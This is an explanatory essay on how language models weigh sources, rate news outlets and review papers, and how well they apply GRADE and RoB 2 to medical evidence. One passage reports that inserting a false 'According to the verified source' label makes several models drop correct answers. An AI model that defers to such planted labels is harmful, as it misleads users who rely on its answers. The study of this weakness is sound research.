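Asking an assistant which sources it favours is an unreliable way to find out. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In another 38, it had the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers, but in practice it gave more weight to those with more. A designer who wants to know which sources an assistant favours therefore has to swap source names on real tasks and see what changes.

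Telling a model to ignore the source doesn't work well either. In the AllSides experiment, an instruction not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no bearing on its prices, and the models' choices changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption about the shop with another, which may be false.

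The preference also fell by 3 to 28 points when the researchers listed the same price for both products, which suggests that the models had been using the shop's name to guess the missing price. An assistant might use a journal's name in the same way when an abstract leaves out the sample size, although this experiment covered only products.

### When the favoured source is wrong

Source preference does the most obvious damage when it leads a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions, adding "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, this note overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. The researchers varied the note's wording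 for the five open-weight models, and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most.

A user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer usually had less influence. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) likewise found that models generally gave more weight to claims from documents than from users, although Llama 3.1 70B did the reverse on one test.

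Developers train models not to agree with users too readily, but this may do little to stop models from agreeing too readily with sources. Kumar and Chopra identified the patterns of internal activity linked to endorsement by a user and endorsement by a source, then removed them one at a time. In three open-weight models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11.

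Changing an answer can be reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, a verified source gives the only other possible answer, and verified sources are right 95% of the time. The odds favour the source by (0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.80 ÷ 0.20), or nearly 5 to 1, so the model should switch. The danger is that "verified" was only a label in the prompt, and anyone can put that label on a web page.

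### Models as judges of news outlets

Models can also rate sources explicitly. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' home pages and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the models' answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and ownership. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, are now well behind the leading ones.

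All six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the sites it rated unreliable. Some did much worse on reliable sites, with GPT-4o mini classifying 32% of them as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Results were similar against a second rater, Media Bias/Fact Check. Several models agreed with more than 90% of its high and low ratings, but the same two models classified about three quarters of its medium-credibility sites as unreliable.

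Those errors would matter a great deal if an assistant used the verdicts to filter sites. Even if Llama 4 Maverick caught 97% of unreliable sites, an "unreliable" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.97 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.8. If one in ten sites in a set of search results were unreliable, at most 24% of the sites it flagged would be unreliable.

The errors also had a political pattern. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models were more likely to reject right-leaning ones than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so models may confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't think the pattern shows partisanship. A disagreement with NewsGuard doesn't by itself show which rating is wrong. Either way, an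 assistant that relied on the models' verdicts would be more likely to leave out a conservative newspaper that NewsGuard rates reliable.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert ratings and surveys of the public. The models agreed closely with the experts and less well with the public. For American outlets, the models' ratings were closest to the views of people on the centre-left, but ratings for German outlets showed no such clear pattern. A finding about political bias in one country may therefore not apply in another.

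Loru and colleagues argue that the models rely on word associations and statistical patterns instead of reasoning about evidence. When asked for keywords to explain their verdicts, the models linked reliable sites with words such as "transparency" and "local news", and unreliable ones with "conspiracy", "trump" and "deep state". Keywords that only summarised a site's content were similar for both groups. These results fit the argument, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, just as its stated preferences may not match its choices. A stronger test would be to change only the political words on a home page and check whether the verdict changes.

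The researchers also gave models only a site's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore needed little from the page itself, and they seem to have relied more on memory of a site's reputation than on its vocabulary. They may even have memorised the experts' ratings, since Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B named AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations. If so, some of the agreement with experts comes from repeating their verdicts, and it may not extend to a site that nobody has rated.

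Ordinary readers are not clearly a better standard. Loru and colleagues had 50 people and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps to judge Italian-language news sites. On the 27 sites both groups rated, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's ratings. The agents caught every unreliable site but rejected 77% of the sites that people accepted.

### Prestige when models review papers

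Experiments have shown that a famous name can change human reviewers' verdict on a paper, so researchers have run similar tests on models. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under invented authors' names, attributing each paper in turn to Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities. The model scored papers with the less prestigious affiliations about 1.0% lower when acting as an editor and 0.6% lower when acting as a reviewer. It also recommended rejecting them more often (7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7%), but that difference was barely statistically significant.

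The penalty is small, but a leading journal had already accepted all ten papers, so the penalty could be larger for papers closer to the borderline. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that saying a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised the scores two models gave it by an average of 0.25 points.

A model can also favour a source without changing its final score. Suppose a model gives a paper a 60% chance of scoring 6 and a 40% chance of scoring 7, and a more famous affiliation changes those chances to 52% and 48%. The most likely score is still 6, but the average rises from 6.40 to 6.48. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found preferences for prestigious institutions in such averages even when the final ratings looked neutral. Senior authors and authors with long publication records also received higher ratings.

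Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of prestige when two open-weight models reviewed 165 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores varied just as little. But the models barely reacted to quality either, so this is weak evidence that they ignore prestige. When they read only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human reviewers gave 3.4 to clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

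Newer models can still rate a paper differently depending on who did the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), all six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when a paper said that AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it credited an AI research agent. The reviewers showed no significant penalty when a paper disclosed help from AI with writing, code or research.

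Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from models and point out that software can do this more strictly than a journal can with human reviewers. Deleting the names may not be enough, because GPT-4o-mini recognised who had really written six of the ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

### When favouring an institution makes sense

Howell and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the papers were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about their quality. But a reviewer who sees only one version doesn't know that, and a university's name could in principle be evidence of things a reader can't check, such as whether the researchers recorded the data honestly. The experiment therefore shows that the name has an effect, but not that the effect should be zero. Other evidence suggests it should be small, since the prestige of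 an author's institution did not predict replication in the data that Dougherty and Horne examined.

The same difficulty arises with human decisions. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined 10,416 borderline submissions to a machine-learning conference. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors could be identified from a preprint and 0.2 for the others. This suggests that knowing who wrote a paper influenced decisions, but the decision-makers may also have noticed quality that the scores missed.

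Invented facts make the problem worse, because no choice between them can be a mistake. Schuster and colleagues describe which sources the models favour and don't claim that the order is right or wrong. Suppose civil registries are right about birth dates 95% of the time and social media users 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they give different dates and one of the dates is right, the registry is right with probability (0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), or 89%. A model with no other information should move from 50% to 89%, a shift of 39 points. Before its extra training, Gemma-3-4B shifted by only 3.4 points towards government sources over social media. If those accuracy figures were realistic, its preference would be much too weak.

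The right amount of deference also depends on the subject. A registry has good records of births, but a government department may be a poor source on whether its own programme failed. Schuster and colleagues note that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups may know more about their own situation than officials do. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always put newspapers above individuals would wrongly rank *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

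To learn whether a model's ranking of sources helps its users, researchers would need questions with known answers and sources that are right about as often as in real life. They could then count how often the model rejected a false claim from a respected source and how often it accepted a true claim that corrected the model's own mistake. Kumar and Chopra propose measuring both, because a model could do well on the first measure by ignoring its sources altogether.

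## How well do language models apply GRADE?

Suppose the user with migraine asks an assistant how strong the evidence for her supplement is. The assistant could grade from memory the claim that the supplement prevents migraine, judge one trial's risk of bias from its report, or collect the data from all five trials and rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. Only the third task counts as applying GRADE, because GRADE rates the whole body of evidence. Researchers have mostly tested the first two, which are easier, and a model that does well on one task may do badly on another.

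### Grading a claim from memory

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 open-weight models short clinical claims and asked them to rate the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included general, medical and reasoning models. Sixteen returned usable grades. Their grades matched the labels a median of 22.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help (21.8%).

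Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier to predict the label from a model's internal activity as it processed the claim. The classifier was right about 47% of the time. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that label. The classifier's accuracy is therefore weak support for the idea that the models contain information about evidence that they fail to report.

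Rank correlation is a fairer measure here because giving every claim the same grade gets no credit. The classifier's scores tended to rise with the labels (a correlation of about 0.34), while the stated grades were unrelated to them (−0.03). But the classifier mostly detected vocabulary. A program that only counted words and word fragments in the claims separated the grades better than the classifier did, and combining the two was worse than counting words alone. The labels came from three grading schemes, and a classifier trained on two of them did no better than chance on the third.

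Another problem is that no GRADE rater had assessed about 96% of the graded claims, which came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh sorted these trials by the database's risk-of-bias score and labelled the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". No trial in this set could therefore be labelled "high", the rating at which GRADE starts randomised trials, and each trial's label depended on how it compared with others in the database.

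About three quarters of the "high" labels belonged to medical practices that a randomised trial had later overturned. The labels recorded how strong the evidence had seemed before the trial, so a model that answered "low" because of the trial would have been marked wrong.

The models also had only a sentence to grade, with no studies, and a trained rater couldn't apply GRADE to that either. The experiment therefore can't show that models are bad at GRADE. But users have good reason to ignore a grade that a similar model gives a claim from memory, because the grades in the experiment didn't track even a rough measure of trial quality. The closed models behind most commercial assistants might do better, but the experiment didn't include them.

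### Appraising one trial

To test a model on a single study, researchers usually give it a trial report and compare its judgement of the risk of bias with a human one. Many use RoB 2, a Cochrane tool from 2019. Reviewers answer 22 questions about five areas where bias can arise. One question is whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Flowcharts turn the answers into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area, and the overall judgement is usually that of the worst area. Before language models were used for this work, a 2016 program called RobotReviewer used older machine-learning methods to apply the tool that RoB 2 replaced.

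Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave GPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials and compared its judgements with those in Cochrane reviews, all of which had used the older tool. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply RoB 2 to 40 trials and compared its ratings with those of three trained reviewers. Half of those trials were assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and half for the effect of sticking to it. The last column of the table, calculated from the human ratings, shows how a program would have scored by always giving the most common rating.

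| Overall risk of bias | Model's agreement with people | Agreement from one constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 75 trials | 50.7% | 70.7% ("high") |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 trials, effect of assignment | 65% | 75% ("some concerns") |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 trials, effect of sticking to treatment | 70% | 100% ("high") |

A constant answer would be useless in practice because it can't distinguish a good trial from a bad one, which the models could do to some extent. The Cochrane reviewers agreed with 28 of GPT-4o's 30 high-risk ratings, but they had rated 12 of the 24 trials it called low risk as high risk. An assistant built on that model could pass on its high-risk ratings with some confidence, but not its low-risk ones. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it saw only the methods section, while the reviewers could consult the whole paper and the trial's protocol.

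Both models did better on narrow questions than on overall judgements. GPT-4o agreed with the reviewers 78.7% of the time about bias from the randomisation process, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 83.2% of RoB 2's individual questions as the reviewers had. In one case, Claude correctly extracted a statement that a psychologist had generated the random list with Excel's RAND function, but then answered that the paper gave no information about randomisation. It also miscounted how many participants had started and finished a trial, which led it to answer later questions about missing data incorrectly.

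Models don't all make mistakes in the same direction. GPT-4o was too lenient, judging 24 trials to be low risk where the reviewers had found only 12. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with expert reviewers on 245 trials in children and found the models too cautious, often choosing "no information" when the paper contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best result, an F1 score of 0.71 (1 is perfect), when it had the full paper. It scored 0.66 when it saw only the passage that the experts had marked as evidence. Designers therefore can't correct models in general by making every rating a little stricter, and they should probably let the model read the whole paper.

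### Clear questions and vague ones

The wording of a checklist affects how well models apply it. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality* (Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025), eight models answered 27 yes-or-no questions about each of 100 systematic reviews. The best, a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on 300 other reviews, matched the human answers 96.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, but the yes-or-no questions and plentiful examples seem to have made up for its age.

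Results on a 26-item checklist for health economics papers were much more uneven. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared a model with eight reviewers on 110 papers, and agreement ranged from 28.2% to 95.5% across items. The four-point scale caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, agreement ranged from 52.7% to 99.1%. They found no case in which the model had invented content, so the disagreements were about whether a paper had done enough to satisfy an item. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* likewise found that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 came closest to human ratings on tools with well-defined criteria for each answer.

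Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, treated disagreements between models and experts as a sign of faults in the checklist. They gave five models, including GPT-5-mini, a 21-item checklist for studies that follow groups of people over time. On one yes-or-no item, average agreement with the experts was only about 10%. Random answers would have agreed about half the time, so the models were consistently interpreting the question in the opposite way from the experts.

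The researchers then rewrote the ambiguous items, for example by splitting two-part questions, and agreement improved. However, only the models answered the new wording, while the experts had answered the old one, so this doesn't show that people would agree with each other more often on the revised checklist. The models' total scores often ranked the studies in roughly the same order as the experts' scores did, as long as the researchers kept only the items with high agreement. That might be enough for an assistant that only has to decide which of two studies deserves more weight.

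### Breaking the tool's own rules

Newer models are better at the individual steps but still don't reliably follow the procedure. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 626 RoB 2 assessments from 201 trials. The researchers compared the judgement each model gave directly with the judgement that RoB 2's flowcharts give when applied to the model's own answers to the 22 questions.

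Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It handled conditional questions correctly 98.9% of the time, skipping those that its earlier answers had made irrelevant, and its overall judgement followed from its judgements of the five areas in 99.6% of cases. But only 45.1% of its assessments obeyed the rules from beginning to end. The figure was 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23.8% for GPT 5.1, and less than 2% for four of the six open-weight models.

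The researchers describe this as errors compounding, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro most of the trouble came from one area.

| Area of possible bias | How often Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement matched its own answers |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 95.1% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 58.5% |
| Missing data | 87.9% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 97.5% |
| Choice of which result to report | 99.1% |

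Multiplying the five rates gives 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five areas matched. If the model had followed the rules for departures from the intended treatment 95% of the time, the product would have been 77%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with reviewers was also lowest in that area, which includes questions that reviewers often can't answer from one sentence in the paper, such as whether patients switched treatments because of the trial itself.

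On the whole, the models were less accurate when they broke the rules than they would have been if they had followed them. When the researchers replaced the direct judgements with the ones that the flowcharts gave based on the models' answers, accuracy rose by 2–24%, depending on the model.

A separate test on 659 trials compared the sentences that models and human reviewers quoted as evidence. Even when the quotations were nearly identical, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a different judgement from the reviewers 18.6% of the time, and the worst model did so 40.1% of the time. An accurate quotation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's rating follows from it.

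The researchers also report that 32–48% of all answers were correct "blind guesses", meaning that the judgement was right but the model's quotation overlapped less than 80% with the reviewer's. That label is too harsh, because papers often mention a fact more than once, and a model can support a correct judgement with a sentence the reviewer didn't choose. When the researchers required only 10% overlap, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash fell to 3.1%, so in most of its supposed guesses the model had quoted at least some of the reviewer's words.

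### Rating a body of evidence

Besides completing a checklist for each trial, a GRADE rater has to weigh the trials against each other, choose a threshold, and consider imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Published tests of automated ratings have mostly used fixed rules for these steps rather than a language model's own judgement.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that rates the evidence in systematic reviews of randomised trials. Its designers compared its ratings with those in 115 Cochrane reviews and found 63.2% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Pairs of experienced reviewers have agreed with each other about as well, although a simple percentage doesn't distinguish ratings that differ by one level from those that differ by three.

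URSE applies an adaptation of GRADE, and its accuracy varied with the kind of judgement.

| What URSE assessed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imprecision, from the number of participants | 0.97 |
| Inconsistency, from I² | 0.90 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 |
| Methods of the review itself | 0.98 |

The product of these four figures is 62%, close to the overall agreement of 63.2%. That may be partly a coincidence, because a program can get one item wrong and still reach the right rating. But it suggests that risk of bias, the item that depends most on reading and interpreting papers, was the main source of error.

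The high scores are also for simplified versions of GRADE judgements. A program can easily find the number of participants, but GRADE raters judge imprecision mainly by whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold that matters to patients. A rule based on I² alone would always mark down the knee-injection trials, even when the only question was whether the injections relieve pain. URSE's designers conclude that full automation isn't appropriate, because GRADE depends on judgement and context.

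Agreement was much higher in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote decision rules for study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency, and applied them to 374 treatment comparisons. The automated ratings matched the reviewers' final ratings in every comparison with only one study and in 96% of those with more than one.

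These figures overstate how well the rules work, for two reasons. First, 292 of the 374 comparisons had only one study, so there was no inconsistency between studies to assess. Second, the reviewers saw the suggested rating before they confirmed or changed it, so some may have accepted ratings they wouldn't have reached on their own. The rules also started from risk-of-bias and indirectness ratings that the researchers already had for each study, and two people had made the indirectness ratings. The result is good evidence that a program can carry out the routine steps of GRADE once someone has made the difficult judgements, but not that a model could make those judgements.

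Neither test shows how well a leading model of late 2026 would read the trials, extract the data and rate the certainty for each outcome. The better models of early 2026 were already good at answering factual questions about a single trial, so they would probably beat URSE at its weakest step. The risk-of-bias tests don't measure whether these models can choose sensible thresholds and weigh several flaws against one another.

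### GRADErater

The GRADE Working Group is developing a tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, explain that the team turned official GRADE guidance into explicit decision rules for each reason to change a rating, and had GRADE experts validate them. The rules cover ordinary meta-analyses, which compare two treatments, and network meta-analyses, which compare several. The team's principles for the tool include transparency and human oversight.

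The team has put a first version of GRADErater online and is evaluating its rules and interface. It plans to revise both and present the result to the Working Group before seeking formal approval. Generative AI features are to come later, so the first version evidently relies on written rules. Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop*, a programme for a two-day meeting in November, lists the launch of the prototype and a session on GRADEbot, which is meant to help people use GRADE.

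Gordon Guyatt's group is working on another tool, for the comparisons that Core GRADE covers. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, writes that no AI tool for these tasks is yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. He lists what a human reviewer still has to specify, including:

- the question and the source of the baseline risk
- the threshold, and the smallest important difference for each outcome
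- how much of the evidence has to come from high-risk studies before the rating drops
- which subgroups to examine, and which of them should show the larger effect

He also wants the tool to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them.

A systematic reviewer can supply all this, but someone asking an assistant about a migraine supplement almost certainly won't. The assistant would have to fill in the list itself, and its choice of threshold alone could lower the evidence rating by one level. The assistant could at least tell the user which threshold it used.

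The two projects may also produce tools that rate the same cohort studies differently, because the Working Group's guidance and Core GRADE can start non-randomised evidence at different levels. This could happen even if each tool followed its own guidance consistently.

### Fixed rules and free generation

Language models often give different ratings when they receive the same inputs again, unlike a program that applies fixed rules. When Rose and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 75 methods sections a second time, its overall judgement matched its first one in only 74.7% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer on 85.2% of RoB 2 items across two runs. Over 60 runs on the same set of reviews, the GPT-3.5 model trained by Marques-Cruz and colleagues never changed its answers to 18 of the 27 checklist questions, but changed some of its answers to the other nine.

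Rules don't remove variation in their inputs, though. If a model reads a trial as blinded in one run and unblinded in the next, the flowchart will produce two different ratings. Rules also can't settle disputes about judgement. Careful raters could defend anything from high to very low for the five trials of the migraine supplement. A rule that rated every open-label trial as high risk of bias whenever patients decide for themselves whether to seek care would always favour the same side of that dispute. The rating would be stable, but users might mistake that stability for agreement among experts.

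A bad rule causes the same error in every review that uses it. This could affect thousands of ratings before anyone notices, but a single correction then fixes them all. A model's errors are more scattered, so a reviewer who finds one learns little about where the next will be.

Combining the two looks better than using either alone. A model answers narrow factual questions and quotes the passages it relied on, a program applies the rules, and a person checks the answers that matter most. ROBoto2 works this way. Huang, Tang and colleagues found an improvement when they enforced the flowcharts, which supports this approach. A similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives weaker support. In the trials about sticking to treatment, enforcing the flowchart raised agreement on departures from the intended treatment from 55% to 95%. But the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so a flowchart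 that always ended in "high" would also have reached 95%.

The main attraction of such systems is that they save time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for a human reviewer. Checking the model's answers would take up some of the time saved, especially in the area where models do worst.

### Why agreement with people is a limited target

Nearly all these studies score a model by how often it agrees with human raters, who often disagree with each other. In Chintalapati and colleagues' study, two expert annotators applied RoB 2 to the same 20 papers and agreed with a kappa of only 0.40. Rose and colleagues cite estimates of agreement between people ranging from 16% to 81%.

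Disagreement of this kind limits the score even a perfect model could get. Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. A model that was always right would agree with either reviewer only 80% of the time, while one that copied a reviewer's mistakes would get a perfect score against that reviewer.

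Human ratings can also reflect habits that a model shouldn't copy. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that some Cochrane reviewers had assumed a trial concealed its treatment assignments properly because an experienced investigator and an established trial network had run it, although the paper didn't mention concealment. Their own reviewers went by what the paper reported. A model that did the same would score lower against Cochrane's ratings because it didn't infer proper concealment from the researchers' credentials.

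The same level of agreement can look weak or excellent depending on the statistic. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2 for a system called otto-SR, far above the kappas in other studies. But 0.98 is a Gwet coefficient, which corrects for chance differently. Suppose two raters each judge 90 of 100 trials to be low risk and 10 to be high risk. They agree on 84 trials, 82 low and 2 high. Cohen's kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The simplest Gwet coefficient for the same ratings is (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.80. Kamso and colleagues also used a Gwet coefficient, so their figures aren't comparable with URSE's kappa of 0.44 either.

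The otto-SR researchers improved on the usual target in one respect, by having people adjudicate the ratings without knowing their source rather than taking the original reviewers' ratings as correct. This should remove careless mistakes, though not errors that the adjudicators share with the original reviewers.

Some published scores are probably too high because researchers may have adjusted their prompts to suit the test cases. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tests of models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers didn't report setting aside the test cases before refining their prompts. Models may also have seen the published Cochrane ratings in training. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) found that even among 118 papers with a purely favourable view of a model, 52% reported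 that it fell short of the reliability or performance its intended use required.

Researchers could avoid human ratings by repeating Gartlehner and colleagues' stability test with a model in place of the professional reviewers. The later trials would have to be published after the model's training ended. Otherwise, the model could rate a result low just because its training text included the trial that overturned it.

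## Can a formal grade disguise institutional bias?

A model that applied GRADE perfectly could still pass on an institution's bias, because it can grade only the studies that somebody chose to fund and publish. Taken together, those studies may make a treatment look better or worse than it is. This bias in the evidence is different from bias in the grading, which occurs when a rater treats the same evidence differently depending on who produced it or what they found. A fair-minded rater can avoid bias in the grading but can't restore a trial that a company never published.

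### From the funder to the label

Suppose a company sells a patented drug that competes with the migraine supplement. People make several kinds of decisions before a user sees a label on either treatment, and each decision leaves out some information.

| Step | Who decides | What a user who sees only the label can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Companies, governments, charities | Which treatments nobody paid to test |
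| Question | Sponsors and researchers | Which doses, comparisons and outcomes they passed over |
| Publication | Researchers, sponsors, editors | Which trials and results stayed unpublished |
| Panel | Guideline organisations | What the members stood to gain, and who disagreed |
| Grade | Raters | Which flaws lowered the rating, and which way they push the result |
| Label | The assistant's designers | Which outcome and threshold the rating refers to |

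A drug company can pay for large trials out of its sales, while a firm selling a herbal supplement that any rival can also sell has less reason to fund them. In ten years, the drug might have a high rating and the supplement a low one, even if no rater made a mistake. A user who compared the ratings might conclude that the drug works better, when the difference partly reflects who could afford trials.

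In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in registered trials with those that British patients and clinicians wanted researchers to study. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the patients' and clinicians' priorities, 37% of the treatments in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

Sponsors also choose what to compare their product with. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reported that 90% of the company-funded trials they examined, which compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine tended to beat risperidone when olanzapine's maker paid for the trial, and to lose when risperidone's maker paid. Each trial might pass a checklist even though their results conflict.

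A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues gives the broadest evidence on sponsorship. It covered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

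Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how well they had randomised patients, concealed the assignments or followed patients up, and the company-funded studies did better on blinding. A rater using the standard checklist would therefore have missed whatever caused the gap in results. Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies may drop weak products early and run large trials only on promising ones. Raters who know who funded the studies can still lower the grade by one level for suspected publication bias.

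Selective publication can change a whole literature. For example, some antidepressant trials were never published, and others were published as if their results were positive. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published reports with the US Food and Drug Administration's files and calculated that the published trials showed an effect 32% larger than the agency's data did.

Publication bias can also arise without a profit motive. Annie Franco and colleagues followed 221 social science experiments run through a publicly funded survey programme. In 2014 they reported that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, mostly because researchers never wrote up the null ones.

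The evidence about panels is weaker. In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues found that guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to favour a treatment when their authors had financial conflicts of interest. The estimate came from 86 guidelines, and its confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain the difference.

When someone copies only the final grade from a summary-of-findings table, readers lose the raters' reasons for it. In a letter to *The BMJ* responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* by Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), one doctor complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. An assistant could do the same by giving a result an official-looking grade without mentioning who funded the research.

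### Why institutions under suspicion adopt rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials like numbers because "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Experts who have secure public trust can rely on their own judgement, but those with powerful critics need a procedure that looks the same whoever carries it out, so that opponents can't attribute a decision to favouritism.

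One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law made flood-control projects depend on benefits exceeding costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and over the following decades the government responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. British actuaries, by contrast, had enough standing to insist on their own judgement, and told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could show whether an insurance company was sound.

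Cost-benefit rules restrain officials because outsiders, such as a railway's lawyers, can check the arithmetic. But they also shift the argument to choices that fewer people examine, such as whether to count boating among a dam's benefits. GRADE's thresholds involve similar choices. AI companies now have a motive much like that of the Army Corps of Engineers. Users have little reason to trust a company's private judgement about medicine, so a grade from a recognised method appeals to the company whether or not it makes the answers more accurate.

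### Inference by false ascent

In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) examines how people come to give a narrow measure more authority than is justified. Philosophers call this mistake "inference by false ascent". Someone designs a measure for one purpose, then people redescribe it in more abstract terms and use it for other purposes that the abstract description seems to cover.

The journal impact factor grew out of citation counts meant to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People began to call it a measure of "scientific impact". Because articles and researchers can also have impact, people used it to judge those too, without having to falsify any numbers.

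Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that predict whether a study will replicate. Their designers trained them on 96 psychology studies, using the replication teams' verdicts, and reported accuracy of 65% to 78% on other studies. The teams judged that only 39% of the training studies had replicated, but 68% had a significant effect in the original direction when the original and new data were pooled. The designers still described the models as predicting "replicability" in general and suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings. A small replication can find the same effect as the original, and make the original claim more believable, but still count as a failure because its result isn't significant.

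Lee thinks AI tools for judging science are especially vulnerable to this mistake. People disagree about what the tools should measure, users can easily apply a score from one setting in another, and designers may choose a measure because it gives them more training data. But reusing a measure is not a fallacy if the measure works for the new purpose.

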